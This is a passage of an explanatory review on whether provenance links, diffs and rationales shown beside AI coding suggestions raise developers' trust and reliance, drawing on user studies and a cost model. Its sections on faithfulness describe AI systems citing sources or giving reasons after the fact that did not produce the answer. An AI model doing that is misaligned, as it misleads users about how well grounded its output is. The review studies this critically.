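# Does Showing Evidence Beside AI Code Suggestions Raise Developers' Trust?

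## What coding assistants show beside a suggestion, and what trust means

AI coding assistants are programs that use large language models to propose code to software developers. Two well-known examples are GitHub Copilot, from the code-hosting company GitHub, and Cursor, a code editor built around AI. Here, a suggestion means anything such a tool proposes that a developer can accept, edit or reject. Many tools also show some of the material behind a suggestion, such as a link to a file, a marked-up view of the change or a sentence giving reasons. This evidence is meant to help developers decide which suggestions to take. Whether it does is a separate question from whether it makes them trust the tool more.

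Suggestions take four main forms, and the developer decides on each at a different moment. A completion appears as dimmed text at the cursor while she types. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, Tab accepts it, Escape dismisses it, and a shortcut accepts only the next word. A chat answer appears in a panel beside the code, and she decides whether to copy or apply its contents. A review comment is about a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that others review before it goes into the project. Copilot can be one of the reviewers, and GitHub notes that its comments often include a change the developer can apply in a few clicks. She can also reply, hide the comment or mark it as resolved. An agent, which is an assistant that carries out a whole task by itself, can write the entire pull request, and the developer then decides whether to merge it.

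Agents also work inside the editor, but ignoring an agent's edit leaves it in the code, whereas ignoring a completion rejects it. According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, the edits that Copilot's agent leaves for review are already on disk when the developer first sees them. The developer can choose Keep or Undo, and staging the file for the next commit also counts as Keep. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* therefore advises developers to inspect the changes before committing, merging or opening a pull request.

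### Three kinds of evidence

Before answering, an assistant may search for relevant material, such as code from the same project, documentation or past reviews, and add it to the model's input. This is called retrieval, and the material is called retrieved evidence when the tool shows it with the suggestion. In spring 2026, GitHub extended Copilot's semantic search, which matches by meaning, to any project open in VS Code and added exact-text search across repositories (GitHub, 2026).

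To see what evidence can do, suppose an online shop has a function, `sendReceipt`, that emails a receipt to the address in a customer record. Sometimes there is no record, so the function receives "null", the programming term for no value, and crashes. The assistant suggests a null check, one line at the top that ends the function early if the customer is null.

The tool might add a provenance link, which leads from a suggestion to the source it is supposedly based on. Here it leads to `sendInvoice`, a similar function in the same project that starts with the same line. The developer can use the link to check whether the project already handles missing customers this way. She still has to judge whether a missing customer should be handled the same way for a receipt as for an invoice.

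A diff marks the lines that a change adds and removes, but doesn't include the reasons for them. If it shows one line added and none removed, for example, the developer can confirm that the tool changed nothing else in the file.

A rationale gives the reasons for a suggestion and usually comes from the same model. An example is "Guest buyers have no customer record, so the function should stop before it reads the email address." The developer can test this claim by checking whether guest orders arrive with a null customer.

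A suggestion can be wrong even when the link, the diff and the rationale are all accurate. Suppose guests type in an email address at the checkout and expect a receipt. The null check stops the crash, but guests now get no receipt, and no error appears. The developer needed to know that the shop's guests expect receipts, and none of the evidence includes that.

Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, gives a hypothetical example of a fuller display for a similar bug, in which refunds fail with a null error. The assistant shows the issue report, the failing test, the commit that introduced the fault and the project convention that the patch follows. It also states an assumption for the developer to confirm, that callers never have a good reason to pass an empty payer identifier. In the receipt example, only that last item would have pointed towards the mistake.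 Melo is responding to a complaint that existing tools often explain what the code does but not why it suits the project.

### What the products show in late 2026

Coding assistants show the least evidence beside completions. VS Code's documentation describes no source link or rationale beside the dimmed text, so the developer judges the code by reading it. Chat answers come with more evidence. In Visual Studio, Microsoft's larger development environment, a References list below each answer shows the context that Copilot used, according to Microsoft's *Manage chat context with references*. Assistants normally show agents' edits as diffs, and Microsoft has added a view to Visual Studio 2026 that puts the diffs of all changed files on one page.

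Review comments contain the most prose. Cursor's *Bugbot* describes a reviewer that writes an explanation and a proposed fix by default. To see which of the project's rules went into the review, a developer has to add `verbose=true` to the command that starts it. Copilot's comments may end by crediting a particular outside tool or set of stored instructions, and a linked session log lists the tools the reviewer called. In these two product families, then, developers see the least evidence when they make their fastest decisions.

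*Beyond Autocomplete* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) complains that the minimal interfaces of coding assistants conceal which files the tools consulted. This still applies to completions, but no longer to chat in Visual Studio.

### Source support and faithfulness

A link or rationale can fail in two separate ways: it can lack source support or faithfulness. Source support means that the cited source bears out what the suggestion attributes to it. Faithfulness means that the link or rationale reflects what produced the suggestion. The link in the example has source support, because `sendInvoice` does begin with a null check. It may still be unfaithful, because the model may have written the null check because such checks are common in the code it learned from, and a search may have found `sendInvoice` afterwards. The rationale may also be unfaithful, since the fact that guests have no customer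 record can be true without having played any part in generating the line.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction for AI answers with citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved text. They used the term "post-rationalization" for citing a source because it matches information already in the model, without actually using the source to produce the answer. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

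Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a small open model. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article on Ledger. When the researchers added the four words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead. The citation moved for about 14% and 15% of claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set based on web pages. These are general-knowledge questions, so the rates are weak evidence about code. They are probably also undercounts, because even where the citation did not move, the model may have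 answered from its training and then attached a citation.

When a suggestion matches public code, which typically happens less than 1% of the time, Copilot can link to the match. GitHub describes these links as leading to the code's "original public sources", but Copilot finds them by comparing the text of the suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with an index of public repositories. A match is useful for checking a licence, but it cannot establish what the model drew on, because the same few lines may appear in hundreds of projects. For completions, Copilot logs the link only after the developer has accepted the suggestion, so the link cannot affect that decision.

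Ye and colleagues built a prototype, CopilotLens, that more openly works backwards from the finished code. After an agent has finished, a model analyses the change and lists existing functions and documents that "likely guided" it, each with a link. They chose this design because looking inside a model requires access that the companies behind the strongest models do not give. They had not yet tested it with users. Every link in such a list could have source support even if none was faithful, and the developer could not tell from the screen. Visual Studio's References list is a more reliable account of what context Copilot used, but it does not show which entry shaped the answer.

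Faithfulness may not matter much to a developer deciding on a null check. If the linked function exists and the cases are alike, the link has helped, however the tool produced it. Faithfulness matters more for what the developer goes on to believe about the tool. If she wrongly concludes that it reads the project's code before making a suggestion, she will check the next suggestion less than she should.

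### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, adopt a standard definition of trust as the user's attitude that the tool will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Researchers usually measure this attitude by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, here following a suggestion, and researchers measure it by watching what people do. Trust and reliance often go together, but Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe how they can differ. A person may have to rely on a system she does not much trust, or may trust one highly because it tends to agree with her.

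Neither measure shows whether the suggestion was any good. Adding that gives four outcomes:

| | Developer accepts | Developer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Suggestion is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A developer who accepts the null check in a shop that must give guests a receipt has accepted a bad suggestion, so she belongs in the bottom left cell. Appropriate reliance covers both cells on the diagonal, so rejecting a bad suggestion counts as much as accepting a good one. The table doesn't cover a developer who accepts a partly correct suggestion and then fixes it. In that case, it makes more sense to judge her final code than her decision to accept.

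Calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is, has no cell of its own. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right. Two developers each accept 80 suggestions and believe the tool is right about 80% of the time, so both have calibrated trust. The first accepts exactly the 80 right ones. The second accepts at random, and so on average accepts 64 right suggestions and 16 wrong ones, and rejects the other 16 right ones. The two would score the same on a questionnaire and have the same acceptance rate, which is the share of suggestions shown that developers accept. To tell them apart, someone would have to know which suggestions were right.

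Raees and Papangelis point to a further weakness in the table. A developer who was about to type the null check herself, and accepts it when it appears, is counted as relying appropriately even though she hasn't judged anything. In a stricter approach from 2023, people give their own answer first, and only the cases where it conflicts with the advice are counted. The measure is whether they switch when they were wrong and the advice was right, and keep their answer when they were right and the advice was wrong. Of the 22 experiments in their review, 20 collected a first answer. Usage logs can hardly support this measure because everyday programming seldom produces a first answer; a completion tends to arrive before the developer has written her own version.

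### How software engineering research has used the word

Much of the research on coding assistants does not distinguish between these things. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) examined 2,670 papers published between 2022 and 2024 in five leading software engineering conferences and journals. Of these, 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of the 58 defined it, and one used an established model of trust. The final version of the paper by Baltes and colleagues appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in April 2026.

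The count is a little unfair, since trust was a side issue in some of the 58 papers and the search could have missed implicit definitions. The gap between software engineering and the neighbouring field of information systems is harder to explain away. In a separate sample, 20 of 24 information systems papers built on an existing trust model, compared with one of 13 software engineering papers.

Baltes and colleagues mainly criticize the habit of treating a high acceptance rate as trust. They find it in some studies with co-authors from companies that profit when developers adopt the tools, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Not all such studies do this; Wang and colleagues, two of them at Microsoft Research, treat trust as an attitude throughout. Baltes and colleagues point out that people accept suggestions for many reasons, including time pressure and confidence in something other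 than the assistant. A developer who thinks "our tests will catch potential issues" may accept code from an assistant she thinks poorly of, which they call "trust laundering". Even if acceptance did measure trust, it would not show whether the trust was deserved.

They recommend starting from a trust model already used in other fields instead of from acceptance. Mayer and colleagues, whose 1995 model is the most common, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. In their model, trust depends on the other party's perceived ability, goodwill and integrity, and on the person's general readiness to trust. Questionnaires exist for each part. Lee and See adapted the model to automated systems in 2004 and added calibration, which is how well a person's trust matches what the system can do.

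Philosophers distinguish between well-grounded and justified trust. Trust is well-grounded, or calibrated, if it matches how trustworthy the other party is, and justified if it rests on good indications. A person can have either without the other. Someone who reads forged performance reports may be justified in trusting but badly mistaken, while someone who guesses the right level of trust is correct by luck. Links and rationales are meant to supply justification, but an unfaithful rationale that reads well can mislead a developer in much the same way as a forged report.

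Some philosophers, including Annette Baier, go further and connect trust with not monitoring the other party at all. On that view, a developer who opens every link and reads every diff is not trusting the assistant, and evidence could not raise trust directly, however useful it was. Mayer's definition avoids this result because it applies whether or not the person can monitor the other party. Whether evidence raises trust therefore depends partly on which definition a study adopts, and most of the software engineering papers in the review did not adopt one.

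Baltes and colleagues do accept acceptance as a measure of trust in one case, citing the argument that behaviour can stand in for trust when researchers compare different ways of presenting the same AI suggestions. This covers an experiment that shows developers the same null check with and without its link, but not a company's overall acceptance rate.

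## Why evidence might change a developer's decision

If more developers accept the null check when they see the link to `sendInvoice`, the link may have helped them confirm that the line suits the project, or it may only have made the suggestion look well founded. These effects differ when the suggestion is wrong, because a developer who has checked it may reject it, while one who is simply impressed will not.

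### Four mechanisms

The most hopeful possibility is that evidence makes suggestions easier to check. A developer who wants to know how the project treats missing customers can click once on the link instead of searching for similar functions. If evidence works this way, she checks more often, accepts correct suggestions she would otherwise have doubted, and rejects more wrong ones.

Evidence can also persuade people who never examine it. A written reason or a row of links looks like careful work, so the developer becomes more confident in the suggestion, whether or not it is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes a study in which Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on logic questions from the American law school admission test. In that study, explanations improved people's decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong,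 with no clear gain overall.

A third possibility starts from the view that trust means not monitoring, or "trust as anti-monitoring". In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) argue that explanations foster trust only if they justify the belief that a system is trustworthy, and that belief leads people to monitor it less. A developer who comes to trust her assistant this way will open fewer links and accept more suggestions of both kinds without looking. Opening a link is then a sign of doubt. This fits what Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Citations raised people's trust in chatbot answers, but people rated answers lower when they checked the citations.

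Ding and colleagues trace the idea to Baier, whose own view is looser. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she describes trust as letting others take care of something one values, with some discretion over how they do it. The person who trusts therefore risks harm she has not noticed yet. Her definition leaves room for some checking. According to *Baier's Hume*, a chapter on her philosophy, she thought trust could go wrong through constant checking or through a fear of checking at all. She also held that trust depends on the other party's goodwill. A program presumably has none, so in her terms a developer may be relying on it rather than trusting it.

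Ferrario and Loi conclude that explanations do not add to a user's own trust in an AI, though they may add to the public's trust in the AI and its user as a pair. Their example is a doctor using a diagnostic system, but the same could hold for a developer using an assistant. The owner of the online shop can trust the pair partly because the developer does not trust the assistant completely.

Finally, more detail gives a developer more to object to. A rationale that mentions guest buyers might remind her that guests expect receipts, which the null check alone would not. But detail can also prompt mistaken objections, so scrutiny should lower acceptance of wrong suggestions and of some right ones. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) suggests scrutiny as a possible reason why the explanations developers trusted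 most did not lead to the most agreement. The study did not test this explanation and included no wrong AI verdicts.

| Mechanism | Effect if the suggestion is right | Effect if the suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper checking | More acceptance | Less acceptance |
| Persuasion | More acceptance | More acceptance |
| Trust as not monitoring | More acceptance, fewer checks | More acceptance, fewer checks |
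| Scrutiny | Less acceptance | Less acceptance |

Only easier checking improves decisions about both right and wrong suggestions. If an experiment uses only right suggestions, researchers cannot distinguish easier checking from persuasion, and if it uses only wrong ones, they cannot distinguish it from scrutiny. Several mechanisms may also operate at once, in which case the outcome depends on the relative size of their effects.

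### When a check is worth the time

A simple model shows how the effects of easier checking and persuasion can cancel out. Let p be the probability that the suggestion is correct, and L be how much worse it is to accept a wrong suggestion than to reject it. A check takes effort c, measured in the same units as L, and finds an existing error with probability d. Assume for now that a check never flags a correct suggestion as wrong.

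If she accepts without checking, her expected cost is (1 − p)L. If she checks first, she pays c for certain and still suffers the errors that the check misses, so her expected cost is c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L. Checking therefore pays when

c < (1 − p)dL.

Suppose a suggestion has a 90% chance of being right, a wrong one takes an hour to debug, and a check finds half of the errors. A check then saves an average of 3 minutes of debugging (0.1 × 0.5 × 60), so it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. Without a link to similar code, the developer needs 4 minutes to find and read some, so she does better to accept the suggestion unchecked. If a link cuts the check to 2 minutes, checking becomes worthwhile.

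A fluent rationale could raise her confidence that the suggestion is correct to 97%, while the true chance stays at 90%. Her perceived threshold would then fall to 0.03 × 0.5 × 60, or 0.9 minutes, so she would skip the 2-minute check.

| What the tool shows | Time to check | Her estimate of p | What she does | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion alone | 4 minutes | 0.90 | Accepts unchecked | 6 minutes |
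| Suggestion and link | 2 minutes | 0.90 | Checks first | 5 minutes |
| Suggestion, link and rationale | 2 minutes | 0.97 | Accepts unchecked | 6 minutes |

The rationale has cancelled the benefit of the link, and she will not notice, because she expects to lose only 1.8 minutes on average by accepting the suggestion unchecked. A smaller boost would have had the same effect, since a 2-minute check stops looking worthwhile once her estimate passes about 93%. Checking and finding nothing wrong would have justified raising her estimate from 90% to about 95%, but the rationale raised it further without any check.

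A quick check is no use if it cannot find the error. By reading `sendInvoice`, a developer may learn that the project handles missing customers differently, but not that guests expect receipts. If the 2-minute check found only one error in five, the threshold would be 1.2 minutes and she would be right to skip it. A tool designer can therefore do harm by replacing a slow, thorough check with a fast, shallow one, especially if developers feel just as reassured afterwards.

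In the model, scrutiny can cause false alarms, in which the developer rejects a correct suggestion. If checking leads her to reject one correct suggestion in ten, and she then spends 10 minutes writing the code herself, false alarms add an average of 0.9 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.9 minutes, to each check. The threshold drops from 3 minutes to 2.1, so the 2-minute check saves only 0.1 minutes on average.

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) uses a similar calculation to decide whether an assistant should show a suggestion. It compares the time a programmer spends verifying the suggestion with the writing time she saves by accepting it. If she is too unlikely to accept the suggestion, the assistant should not show it.

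Real developers do not work these sums out, and they do not always check a suggestion before accepting it. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), programmers accepted 34% of suggestions on average, but 98% when they were putting off thinking about the suggestion and wanted to keep the code to look at later. Evidence can still help when they return to the code, if it is still on the screen.

### Evidence that lets people verify the answer

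The model does not show which kinds of evidence make a check easier or better. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer. They therefore regard faithfulness as largely irrelevant to a single decision, though they accept that it may help people learn over time what an AI can do.

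Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. A user asks an AI whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and the AI answers yes. If she doubts this, she has to solve the maze herself, so the answer alone has saved her no work. If the AI also highlights a path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, for which finding a solution probably takes exponential time but checking a proposed one is fast.

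The same kind of highlighting can be useless for other tasks. In another of their examples, an AI classes a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced its decision, such as praise for the special effects. The highlights seem to support the decision, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, and the reader has to read all of it to find that out. By contrast, one highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm where Einstein was born.

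Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. Of the 24 where it did not, only three showed this gain, and in those three, people also achieved it when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

This support is weaker than it looks because Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, when the results were already known. Some of their choices are debatable. For example, they class written reasons for answers about long documents as unverifiable in one experiment but verifiable in another, where the reasons were interactive. There may be a good case for that, but unless someone rates verifiability before seeing the results, it is too easy to explain away a failure by calling the explanation unverifiable.

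Fok and Weld make one prediction that a test could clearly disprove. If the maze has three exits and a person must decide which is nearest, they expect no benefit from showing only the path to the AI's chosen exit, because the person would still have to find the other two paths. They expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help.

Later experiments only partly fit the theory. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), AI-written analyses did not significantly change accuracy or reliance when people predicted incomes and reoffending, two tasks where Fok and Weld had said explanations do not enable verification. This is weak support because most theories can accommodate a null result. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) fits less well. People checked AI answers more efficiently with either retrieved passages or AI explanations than with the source document alone, but they relied on the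 AI more with explanations and less with passages. If both aids made checking easier, something else must explain why reliance changed in opposite directions, and persuasion is an obvious candidate.

Code falls somewhere between the maze and the film review in how fully a person can check the answer. A developer can run `sendReceipt` with a null customer to verify that the crash has gone, but not that a guest should go without a receipt. A valid path through the maze proves that the answer is yes, while an invalid one leaves the question open. With code, it is the failed test that is conclusive, because it exposes a fault, whereas a passed test does not rule out other faults.

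### Over-reliance as a choice

At the start of the worked example, the developer was right to skip the 4-minute check, even though one in ten of the suggestions she accepts without it will be wrong. In the four-outcome table, accepting any of those wrong suggestions counts as over-reliance. Fok and Weld call this standard "outcome-graded" and prefer a "strategy-graded" one, by which relying on an AI is appropriate if it can be expected to do better than the person. For example, if a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, deferring to the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

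Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also treat over-reliance as a choice. They propose that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of engaging with the task against those of going along with the AI. Other researchers had attributed over-reliance to mental shortcuts that explanations leave uncorrected or even encourage. Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

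Five studies tested this with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The researchers predicted that the highlighted route would not affect over-reliance in 10-by-10 mazes, because people could easily solve these alone, but would reduce it in 25-by-25 and 50-by-50 mazes. It reduced over-reliance only in the 50-by-50 mazes, so the theory seems better at predicting the direction of an effect than how hard a task must be before evidence helps.

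People also over-relied on the AI more when it wrote its route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") than when it highlighted the route. In an exploratory comparison, the written directions were no better than no explanation. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. In the model's terms, highlighting lowers c and the bonus raises L. The results suggest that, for code, marks on the changed lines may be more useful than a paragraph that the developer has to match to the code.

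But the explanations in these studies always made the error visible, which a rationale for code often doesn't. The rationale for the null check is accurate, yet a developer could read all of it without finding the mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately used perfect explanations so that poor quality would not affect the results, and they leave imperfect ones to future work. They also tried to neutralize trust, for example by withholding the AI's accuracy. The maze experiments are therefore good evidence that making checking easier can work, but they provide little evidence about whether it would still work with a persuasive rationale.

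Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, criticize how this research measured reliance. It counted only over-reliance, so it could have missed people wrongly rejecting good advice. It also didn't record people's answers before they saw the advice, so it counted them as over-relying even if they would have picked the same wrong exit alone.

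In their own experiment, with 274 participants, Casolin and colleagues compared advice alone with advice plus an explanation. The explanation showed which features of the case had influenced the AI, gave similar examples, or did both. None of these improved any form of reliance. Participants whose explanations included examples relied more on wrong advice, even though these explanations seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret. This result fits poorly with the prediction that easier explanations reduce over-reliance. Fok and Weld could answer that a similar example does not verify the case at hand, but the link to `sendInvoice` is also only a similar example.

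## Experiments on sources and explanations with general users

Experiments with developers rarely add or remove the sources beside a suggestion without changing anything else. Researchers have done this several times with users of chatbots and AI search, sometimes with answers the researchers knew were wrong, so these studies are the most direct evidence of how links and written reasons affect trust and reliance. Their participants answered factual questions, rated search results or edited text, but none wrote code. Some researchers also chose material that participants would not know, whereas developers usually know their own projects.

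### Links and rated trust

Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people online in March 2024. Each typed about ten questions of any kind into a website, read ChatGPT's answers, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations, and gave those who saw citations either valid or random links. The valid links were the top Google results for the text of the finished answer, so they were relevant, but ChatGPT had not used them to write it. The random links came from earlier participants' questions.

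Answers scored an average of 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between none and one was statistically significant, but the difference between one and five was not. The reported group sizes of 108, 96 and 101 add up to 305, not 303, though the discrepancy is too small to matter for these averages.

Random links also seemed to raise trust, but less than valid ones. After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimated that valid citations added 0.39 points and that making them random reduced that gain by 0.27, which leaves random links about 0.13 points ahead of no links. They conclude that even random citations raise trust, but they report no direct test of this 0.13-point difference. It could easily be due to chance, since each of the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.09. The published code also treats the 3,040 ratings as independent,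 although each person gave about ten, which makes all of these differences look more certain than they are.

A larger experiment gives better evidence that people trust answers with faulty links. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI-written answers to nine search queries, such as how often adults need vaccines. Some participants saw clickable references and others saw the same text without them. Participants who saw references rated the answers higher on trust, measured by five qualities such as accuracy and believability, and were more willing to share them with a friend.

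For seven of the nine queries, Li and Aral randomly replaced one reference with a broken, invalid or invented one for some participants. They did not change the other two answers because Google's own references for them were already faulty. The replacements made no detectable difference to trust. However, the other links in each altered answer still worked, so the experiment shows only that one bad reference does little to reduce trust. Entirely bad references might reduce it more.

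Li and Aral also showed one group a general description of how Google's system works, including its strengths and weaknesses. On average, the description had no effect on trust. A code rationale is different because it concerns one particular suggestion.

The effect of sources was weaker in a more recent experiment with 5,151 American users of generative AI. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each participant a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or blood pressure medicine. Source icons below the answer did not significantly raise trust compared with no icons. Participants could not open the sources, so the experiment tested only the effect of their appearance.

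Participants were also poor at spotting mistakes. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63, even though one wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. When Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer had been right, trust changed by almost two standard deviations, and the small differences between the ways of showing sources or confidence disappeared. First impressions of a coding assistant may fade similarly if developers find out how its suggestions turned out.

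### Who checks the links

In the study by Ding and colleagues, most people never looked at the links. Each citation appeared as a number, and its web address became visible only when the participant moved the mouse over it. The researchers counted this as checking, which is a generous standard. Even so, people checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%, and only 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. Five links prompted more people to check than one did (59 of 101 people, against 24 of 96), but did not raise trust any further.

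Answers with random links averaged 7.55 when people had checked the links, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no links.

Checking was generally associated with lower trust, but participants chose when to check, so this doesn't show that checking caused the lower trust. A person who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its link, and seeing an irrelevant address might then lower her rating further. She might also be a sceptic who checks often and gives low ratings to everything. To find out whether checking itself lowers trust, researchers would have to instruct a random half of the participants to check.

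Li and Aral found almost the opposite pattern. Participants clicked more on answers they trusted more, but spent less time on them. People can click out of interest as well as doubt, so clicks are a poor measure of either.

Because people rarely checked the links, the gap in ratings between valid and random links is also hard to explain. Anyone who did not move the mouse over the numbers saw the same screen in both conditions. If the whole gap of 0.27 points came from the tenth of answers that people checked, random links would have had to lower the ratings of those answers by nearly three points. Those answers averaged 7.55, less than one point below the ratings for validly cited answers. Ding and colleagues also tested whether finding one bad link lowered people's trust in later answers and found no significant change. Part of the gap is therefore probably a chance difference between the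 groups.

### Right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether sources helped people reject wrong answers, which neither Ding and colleagues nor Li and Aral did. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, each with one response from a fictional AI called Theta. The response was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without three clickable sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once, in random order.

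The explanation was a paragraph of supporting detail from ChatGPT. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and the researchers found them all to be real, relevant and mostly accurate. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants had answered correctly, so that participants would need help. They did not tell participants that Theta was right only half the time, or whether any answer was correct.

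The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as we would expect if they persuade people. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, as we would expect if they make checking easier. Kim and colleagues do not include the 6-point rise among the significant effects they report, but they do include the difference between the effects on right and wrong answers. When participants saw both sources and an explanation, the explanation cancelled most of the sources' benefit on wrong answers.

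Even with sources alone, participants followed more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, partly because the questions were tricky. With no evidence, they agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the wrong answers sounded more plausible.

Which display is best depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right 50% of the time, and participants did best with sources alone, answering 53% of the questions correctly, compared with 52% with both, 48% with explanations alone and 45% with neither. If the agreement rates stayed the same for an AI that was right 90% of the time, participants would do best with both (74%), ahead of explanations alone (72%) and sources alone (69%). Persuading people to follow an AI helps when it is usually right. But anyone who always copied that AI would score 90%, so participants would still be judging its answers poorly with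 every display. This estimate is rough because people might treat a more accurate AI differently.

Participants followed ChatGPT's wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time) than when it was consistent (83.3%). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained such contradictions. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues did not introduce the contradictions deliberately, so those three questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons. Still, several participants said they had noticed the contradiction about Brazil.

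A code rationale can contain the same kind of clue. If the rationale for the null check stated that guests have no customer record and that every buyer gets a receipt, a careful reader would see that the function cannot just stop when there is no record. A more polished rationale that left out the second statement would make the error harder to catch.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. Participants opened at least one source in 26% of the cases where sources were available. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Like Ding and colleagues' comparison of checkers and non-checkers, this difference may arise because careful people are more likely both to check and to be right. The evidence for the effect of offering sources is stronger because Kim and colleagues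 assigned sources at random.

In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud to a researcher, and they opened sources 64% of the time when they had them. One participant accepted an answer about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, then checked the sources and found that ChatGPT had the wrong board size. People probably check more when someone is watching, so a laboratory study of developers could make links look more useful than they are in daily work.

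### Lower trust without more editing

Displaying evidence can also lower trust if it draws attention to what is missing or unsupported. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested such a display with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against a critical reviewer. A chatbot answered participants' questions about the papers while they worked.

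Participants used a different interface for each draft. In the baseline, they could click a sentence in the chatbot's answer to see its source passage, much as in commercial tools. PaperTrail split the answers and the papers into separate claims and matched them. It marked claims in the answer that the papers did not support. It also listed relevant claims from the papers, on teal cards if the answer included them and red cards if it did not.

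Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that participants trusted the AI significantly less with PaperTrail than with the baseline, averaging 3.68 and 4.22 on a seven-point scale. They measured reliance by how much of the AI's draft participants kept, where 1 meant no substantive changes. Reliance averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the baseline, and the difference was not significant. Participants also found PaperTrail less usable.

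Lack of time is one likely reason. The researchers asked participants to aim for 20 minutes per draft, the chatbot was slow, and more than half complained about time. One wrote that the time limit made them depend on the AI more and check less. Another did not believe everything in the answers, but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand". In the cost model, these participants had lowered their estimate of p, but c was still too high to make checking worthwhile.

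The measure of reliance may also have missed some checking, because a participant who verified every claim and found nothing to correct would leave the draft alone and count as fully reliant. One person made no edits but did question the chatbot to test its accuracy. Several participants thought the AI's writing was poor, though, and one compared it to the work of "an eighth grader", so they can't all have left the text alone because they were satisfied with it. Scoring the finished drafts for accuracy would have helped settle this, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not do so.

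It is also unclear whether the lower trust was better calibrated. A red card marks something the answer left out, but a short answer about four long papers has to leave things out, so an omission is not necessarily a fault. Participants may have been reacting partly to the amount of red on the screen. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, mostly for not engaging with the task or because the system was slow. With only 26 people left, they could have missed a moderate change in editing.

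### Why the results seem to clash

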